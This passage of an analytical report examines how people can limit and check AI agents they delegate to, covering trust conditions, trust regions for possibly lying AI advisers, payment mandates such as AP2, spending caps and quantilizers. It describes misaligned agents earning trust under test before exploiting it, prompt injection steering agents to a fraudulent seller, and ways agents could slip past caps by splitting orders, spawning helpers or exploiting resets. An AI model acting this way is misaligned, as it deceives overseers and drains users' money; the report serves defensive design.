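Suppose the designer uses the bound of 1/3 and the quota of 1/6 for one group of patients. If the results are good, it gives the AI unrestricted inputs and a quota of 4/9 for a second group of the same size. At best, the designer gains 1/6 from the first group and 4/9 from the second. At worst, the AI earns trust by gaining 1/6 for the designer on the first group, and the designer then loses 4/9 on the second. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the total is 1/18, the same as the designer would get by keeping the original limits for both groups. If the second group is larger than the first, lifting the limits is worse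 than keeping them.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) models repeated delegation in which honest agents report high confidence only on easy tasks, while strategic agents choose their reports to manage their reputation. Good early results are therefore much better evidence about an agent if it cannot tell when its reputation is at stake, but Astra's awareness of tests suggests that developers cannot assume this.

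### Values, accuracy and reach

A principal with some idea of how an AI is likely to differ from them need not plan only for extremes. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025), the principal assigns probabilities to what the agent values, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it.

A principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent that shares its values only if it "totally trusts" the agent's beliefs. This means that, for any quantity, if the principal learns that the agent's estimate is at least some number, the principal's own estimate must then be at least that number too.

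If the agent's values may differ from the principal's, the condition is stricter. The agent must prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. Few agents, human or artificial, could meet this condition. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is wide.

Delegating a kind of decision requires only that the agent do better on average than the principal would. In one of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. The principal can open it and get the value inside, or leave it shut and get 0. Always opening it earns 2 on average. Before deciding, the agent learns one value that is not in the box. An agent with the principal's values would open the box unless it had ruled out the 8, and would earn 2.33 on average.

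But this agent values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than the principal does, with equal chance. In the first case it always opens the box, for an average of 2. In the second it opens the box only after ruling out the −5, for an average of 1.83. Delegation is worth 1.92, so the principal should decide alone. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a lower score for the agent, but their sum omits two of its successful openings.)

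An agent with a smaller bias, which valued opening a box 0.8 more than the principal does, would still make every choice the principal wanted here, and delegation would be worth 2.33. But it would fail the test for delegating every decision, because it would open a box that was certain to contain −0.5.

The options available to an agent can matter more than its values or accuracy. In another example, the principal can open three boxes and earns 0.67 per box on average. The agent has the same values and beliefs but can also open two better boxes, and earns 1.90. The principal would gain from delegating even if the agent kept 1 per box for itself. But having more options can also make delegation worse. An AI system might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that its user would never have faced, where a small difference in values could do serious harm.

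All these calculations depend on the principal's probabilities, which are hard to estimate for a model that recognises tests. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error which decisions to delegate, and their preliminary simulations converge on the right policy. But the simulated agents follow fixed policies, so they never behave well just to gain trust. Herrmann and colleagues also warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

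### Keeping the decision and asking for advice

A principal who trusts an agent's judgement may still do better by asking for its opinion than by letting it decide. Suppose the principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and a forecaster will estimate it at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks the forecaster is far too cautious, and would treat 60% as certain rain and 40% as certain sunshine. Herrmann and colleagues show that the principal should let this forecaster decide on any bet about rain rather than decide without a forecast. But the forecaster would decline a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it rains, even with an estimate of 60%, while a principal who had heard that estimate would accept.

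*Local Trust*, an essay on the same theory, concludes that people can often improve on a better-informed expert by combining the expert's opinion with their own knowledge. It also stresses that such trust is limited to a subject, so someone who relies on the weather service for rain forecasts should ignore its views on share prices.

An adviser may also lie. Dworczak and Smolin study an AI that reports its belief truthfully with a known probability α and otherwise may say anything. The user assumes that when the AI is not bound to be truthful, it makes the most harmful reports. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the user's best response is to take any report inside a "trust region" at face value and treat any report outside it as if it were on the region's boundary.

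In their medical example, a doctor has her own evidence about whether a patient is ill and also gets a probability from an AI. Errors in either direction are equally bad, and before the evidence arrives every probability is equally likely for each of them. If α is at most 1/2, the doctor should ignore the AI. Otherwise the lower end of the trust region is

{√[(1 − α)(1 + 2α)] − (1 − α)}/(2α),

and the upper end is the same distance from 1. At α = 0.75 the region runs from 0.36 to 0.64, and at α = 0.9 from 0.24 to 0.76. Even at α = 0.99, the doctor should treat a report of 99% as if it were 92%.

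The reasoning resembles that for the best cap. At α = 0.75, some reports above 0.64 come from a truthful AI, whose belief then averages 0.82. The rest come from a misaligned AI that thinks the patient is probably well, with a belief averaging 0.25. The average belief across all these reports is 0.64, so the doctor has no reason to go higher. Unlike most principals in delegation theory, she does not need to commit to this rule, because it is already her best response if the misaligned AI behaves as she fears.

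The doctor should not tell the AI what she knows. An aligned AI would report the same belief either way, but a misaligned one could use the information to choose a more harmful lie.

Advice from an AI that is probably misaligned can still be useful when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diseases and a truthful AI would always name the right one. If the probability α that the AI is aligned is 0.2, the disease it names is correct at least 20% of the time, twice as often as a random guess. Dworczak and Smolin show that in such cases the advice has value whenever α is above 0.1.

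With only two actions and no evidence of her own, the user should usually either follow the AI completely or ignore it. For Fudenberg and Liang's youngest patients and a perfectly informed AI, she should follow it only if her trust in it, α, is above 5/9, because following its advice gains 4/9 if the AI is truthful and loses 5/9 if it is not. Dworczak and Smolin take the AI's information as given and set no quota. If the weight on the worst case stands for the chance of misalignment, a quota of 4/9 lowers the required α to 1/2, and restricting the inputs as well lowers it to 1/10. But the benefit at such low trust is small. With an α of 0.2, the designer gains only 0.003 per patient, and only if an aligned AI gets the most informative inputs the bounds allow.

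## Spending caps and action limits for AI agents

A person who asks an AI agent to buy concert tickets can limit how much it may pay and to whom, even though they can rarely control what it learns from web pages that anyone may have written. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such limits. Card networks have developed similar systems.

Before leaving an AP2 agent to work alone, the user signs a "mandate", a digital document that sets limits, such as two tickets for at most $1,000. To make a purchase, the agent presents the mandate with the purchase details, and the companies handling the order check that the two match. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message takes control of an agent. The protocol therefore treats every agent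 as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires that ordinary code, not a language model, perform every check. Like the max-min rules in earlier sections, the limits are meant to hold whatever the agent's preferences are.

### What each limit measures and who checks it

In AP2, the user can limit a single payment by setting a maximum and, optionally, a minimum. The user can also limit the total paid under one mandate, the number of payments and the time between them, and can list the acceptable sellers and products.

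Visa checks an agent's request against an instruction the user has authenticated, then gives the agent a payment credential for a specific amount and merchant. Visa also requires agents to register so it can verify who is asking. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can set dollar limits and merchant categories in advance, or ask to approve purchases as they happen.

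Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft standard, lets a user sign limits on the amount, payee and merchant. It treats a product's brand, colour and size only as background information. If a user asks for a blue tennis racket under $300 from a particular shop, the automatic checks can stop the agent from paying $400 or using another shop, but may not stop it from buying a red racket.

Some systems also limit actions other than payments. In Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, an agent's operator signs a list of allowed tool calls (actions the agent takes through other software) and a spending cap for each task. The system rejects any proposal that includes a call outside the list.

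| Limit | What it measures | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range (AP2) | The size of one payment | The company that issues the payment credential and, where relevant, the card network |
| Budget (AP2) | Total payments under one mandate | The same companies, using a record of earlier payments |
| Recurrence (AP2) | The number and frequency of payments | The same companies, using the same record |
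| Allowed items (AP2) | Which products the agent buys, and how many | The merchant |
| Purchase instruction (Visa) | The amount and merchant | Visa |
| Allowed tool calls (Bernstein) | Which actions the agent takes | The software that runs the agent |

Limits on totals are harder to enforce than limits on single payments, because whoever checks a total must know about every earlier payment. EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for payment cards, suggested in a September draft framework that cumulative budgets may need a record that all the companies involved can share. Without one, two card providers could each approve $1,000 of spending against the same $1,000 budget.

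An agent might also sign several purchases under one mandate before anyone has recorded the first. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a receipt rejecting one attempt before it signs another. The payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases, but the protocol does not require them to. If they don't, enforcement depends on software run by the agent's operator, and a fault in that software could let the agent exceed the limit.

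### How the largest possible loss grows

A user who caps an agent's purchases at $200 each and $1,000 a month can lose at most $1,000 a month, even if everything the agent buys is worthless. This assumes that a bad purchase does no harm beyond wasting its price.

The $200 cap limits the damage from a single mistake. It also means an agent would need at least five purchases to waste the whole $1,000, which gives the user more chances to notice. The cap alone would not limit the monthly loss, because the agent could keep buying.

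The table shows the largest monthly loss when a firm gives the same limits to several agents.

| Limits | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per purchase | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| $200 per purchase, at most four purchases a month | $800 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| $200 per purchase, $1,000 a month | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| $200 per purchase, $1,000 a month for each of three payees | $3,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
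| $200 per purchase, $1,000 a month per agent, $5,000 a month for all agents together | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Dakota, a payments company, addresses the problem in the fourth row by requiring an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a user can add a payee. Each listed payee has a separate budget, so adding one would raise the total that an agent can spend even if no approved amount had changed. The rule also applies to replacing a payee, because the new one starts with an unused budget.

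Resets and overlapping mandates can also let an agent spend more than a single limit. If a $1,000 monthly cap resets on the first of the month, an agent can spend $1,000 on the last day of one month and another $1,000 the next day. Under Mastercard's draft, a mandate for an agent working alone lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. If a user signed a new 30-day, $1,000 mandate every week, up to five would be active at once, with a combined limit of $5,000. AP2 recommends that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

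A shared cap matters most when agents are likely to fail together. Suppose each of the firm's 20 agents has a 1% chance each month of wasting its whole $1,000. The expected loss is $200 a month whether or not the failures are linked. If the agents fail independently, the chance of losing more than $5,000 is about one in 30 million. If they all run on the same model and one flaw affects them all, the chance is one in 100, and the loss is then $20,000. A shared cap of $5,000 rules out any loss above that amount. The firm should still keep the individual caps, since otherwise one bad agent could use up the whole $5,000.

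### Setting the cap

A user who cared only about the worst case would set every spending cap at zero. A user who sets any higher cap accepts some risk in exchange for useful purchases.

Suppose the first dollar of spending brings the user 50 cents of benefit beyond its price, and this extra benefit falls steadily to zero at $1,000. The agent either shops as the user would or, with probability α, wastes everything the cap allows. Raising the cap by a dollar helps as long as

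(1 − α) × extra benefit > α.

The best cap is $778 if α is 10%, $500 if it is 20%, and $0 if it is one third or more.

A budget in AP2 is a cap, because the agent may leave some of it unspent. A fixed total, which the agent must spend in full, removes a constant bias, as the section on budgets explained. Suppose the user has $600 of worthwhile purchases to make this month. Under a cap of $1,000, an agent that likes spending will waste the other $400. If the total were fixed at $1,000, even an unbiased agent would waste the $400. A cap is therefore better for shopping, where needs vary and unspent money keeps its value. A fixed total suits a task such as dividing an advertising budget among campaigns, where the firm has already decided how much to spend.

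### How much a simple threshold gives up

A price cap is one way to limit what an agent may buy. A principal might do better by choosing the permitted items one by one. Khodabakhsh and colleagues work out how much a principal can lose by using a simple threshold instead of the best possible list.

In the model, the agent chooses one of n actions. It sees what each action is worth to the principal, while the principal knows only how likely each value is. The principal does know the agent's fixed bias for or against each action. Among the actions the principal permits, the agent chooses the one with the highest sum of value and bias. Under a threshold, the principal permits every action whose bias is no larger than some number.

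In one example, a firm lets a specialist choose a piece of equipment. The specialist cares about quality but not price, so the specialist's bias towards each brand equals that brand's price. A threshold on bias is then a price cap.

If the values are independent, the best threshold provably gives the principal at least a third of what the best list would. The best threshold is also much easier to find. With 30 possible actions, there are about a billion lists but only 30 thresholds to compare. Finding the best list is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

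A small example shows how a threshold can fall short. An agent must buy from one of three suppliers.

| Supplier | Value to the principal | Agent's bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 or nothing, with equal chance | $0 |
| B | $12 | $89 |
| C | $200 with a chance of one in four, otherwise nothing | $90 |

The best list permits A and C. The agent chooses C when C is worth $200 and otherwise chooses A when A is worth $100, which gives the principal $87.50 on average. Any threshold that permits C must also permit B, and the agent always prefers B to A. With all three suppliers permitted, the principal's average falls to $59. A threshold that permits only A gives $50, so the best threshold gives the principal about two thirds as much as the best list.

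Part of the proof shows that adding actions like B does limited harm. Suppose the principal adds to the best list every action whose bias is no larger than the largest already on it. The agent will switch only to an action it likes at least as much, so the principal loses at most the largest bias on the list minus the agent's bias towards its old choice. In the example, a switch from A to B costs the principal $88, and the limit is $90. The rest of the proof uses the independence of the values to find a threshold that performs well enough when this loss would be large.

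The guarantee compares a threshold with the best list of permitted actions, which may itself do badly. Khodabakhsh and colleagues describe n actions that are each worth almost 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. If the agent's biases are large and all different, it always takes the permitted action with the largest bias. With ten actions, every list gives the principal about 0.1 on average, while a principal that saw the values would get about 0.65.

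The guarantee also weakens if the values are correlated, or if the agent has an outside option of uncertain value that the principal cannot forbid. With such an option, the principal is not guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best list's value. An AI agent has such an option whenever it can act through a channel that the limits do not cover.

All of these results assume that the principal knows the agent's biases. If the agent's bias towards supplier C were $110 instead of $90, the agent would always choose C, and the principal would get only $50 from the list of A and C. A price cap avoids this problem when the bias comes from ignoring prices, because the principal can see the prices. It gives less protection against an agent that favours a supplier for a hidden reason, such as an instruction planted on a web page.

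### Limiting probabilities instead of amounts

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that does not require the principal to list the harmful actions or say how harmful each one is. She presented the idea at a 2016 workshop while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it.

The principal starts with a trusted baseline, such as the range of actions human assistants take when given the same task. Taylor's "quantilizer" ranks these actions by how well they serve its stated goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q of the baseline. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth, so no action is more than ten times as likely as under the baseline.

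Let γ(a) be the baseline probability of action a, let p(a) be the agent's probability of taking it, and let c(a) be its cost, which is never negative. If p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, then

Expected cost = Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q]c(a)

= (1/q) × expected cost under the baseline.

For example, suppose human assistants make a $10,000 mistake once in 100,000 tasks, for an expected cost of 10 cents per task. The expected cost of this mistake is at most $1 per task with q = 0.1, and at most $10 with q = 0.01. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action might make the mistake every time if the mistake scored well.

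The principal can use this limit without knowing the costs. No looser limit gives the same guarantee for every possible cost, because if some action were more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound. MIRI reports that no other rule with this guarantee does better on the stated goal.

Costs must not be negative, because otherwise the baseline's gains could cancel out its losses. If the baseline gains $10 half the time and loses $10 half the time, its expected cost is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only the losing actions. Its expected cost would then be $10, which is more than any multiple of zero.

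The baseline has to be very safe for the bound to be useful. If human assistants cause a disaster once in 1,000 tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause one every time. Repeated decisions cause a similar problem. Suppose a disaster requires five steps in a row, each of which a human assistant would take one time in ten, so that the whole sequence has a baseline probability of one in 100,000. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 to each step separately could take all five with certainty. Applying q = 0.1 to the whole plan instead would keep the probability to at most one in 10,000, but would leave less freedom to improve on the baseline.

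The benefit of quantilization also depends on how the stated goal is wrong. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), a University of Cambridge abstract for a talk on Ryan Carey's paper, reports that quantilization has the best guarantee when the baseline is good enough and the goal overstates the agent's performance. When the goal understates performance, either copying the baseline or fully pursuing the goal has a better guarantee.

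A quantilizer must also make its random choice honestly, which a principal cannot assume of a misaligned agent. A merchant or card network cannot check a probability from one purchase. But a principal can get the same bound without relying on the agent to randomize, by drawing ten plans at random from the trusted baseline and letting the agent choose one. Together, the ten plans have ten times the expected cost of one baseline plan, and the chosen plan cannot cost more than all ten combined. Its expected cost is therefore at most ten times the baseline's, even if the agent always picks the worst plan. This works only if the agent carries out the chosen plan unchanged.

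### What the limits miss

A spending cap or a list of approved payees does not prevent harm that involves no payment. An agent can delete a file or send it to the wrong person without paying anyone, and an intrusion like the one by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 need not involve a purchase either.

A limit on what the agent may access would be more relevant, but only if something outside the agent enforced it. Models do not always keep to their permitted targets, as OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A payment cap works even if the agent ignores its instructions, because another party refuses the payment. To limit intrusions in the same way, a developer would need a separate system that blocks the agent's connections.

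Limits on the number of actions help only if no single action can do much harm. Suppose a firm allows an agent 100 actions a day and expects a bad action to cost at most $5, so that it expects to lose at most $500 a day. If one permitted action is deleting the only copy of a customer database worth $1 million, that action alone could cost the firm 2,000 times as much. The firm would gain more by forbidding the deletion than by halving the number of actions. It would also have to consider substitutes, since an agent that cannot delete the database may still be able to overwrite it.

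The principal can keep the final decision on actions that nobody can undo. AP2 has a mode in which the user approves the exact purchase, and a merchant can ask an absent user to return and confirm an order. But a user who must approve everything loses most of the benefit of delegating.

An agent can get around some limits by splitting a task. If a firm requires human approval for any purchase above $200, the agent can place five orders of $200 without approval. A monthly cap would still limit the total. AP2 does not let an agent spread one approved shopping list over several checkouts, partly because of the risk of duplicate orders.

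The agent might also pass parts of the task to other agents, a case that AP2's current version does not cover. If each helper receives a new allowance, the possible loss grows with the number of helpers. The principal can prevent this by requiring the helpers' allowances to come out of the first agent's. An agent with $1,000 left could then appoint four helpers, but the five together could spend only $1,000.

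Agents with separate allowances can also combine them. Five agents with $200 each can together buy something that costs $1,000. A firm can put a shared cap on its own agents, but not on anyone else's. Suppose 10,000 people each let an agent spend $100, and a hidden instruction on a popular web page directs all the agents to pay the same fraudulent seller. Each user loses only $100, but the seller receives $1 million. Each user's spending would look normal, so to detect the fraud, a card network or the seller's bank would have to add up the payments by recipient.
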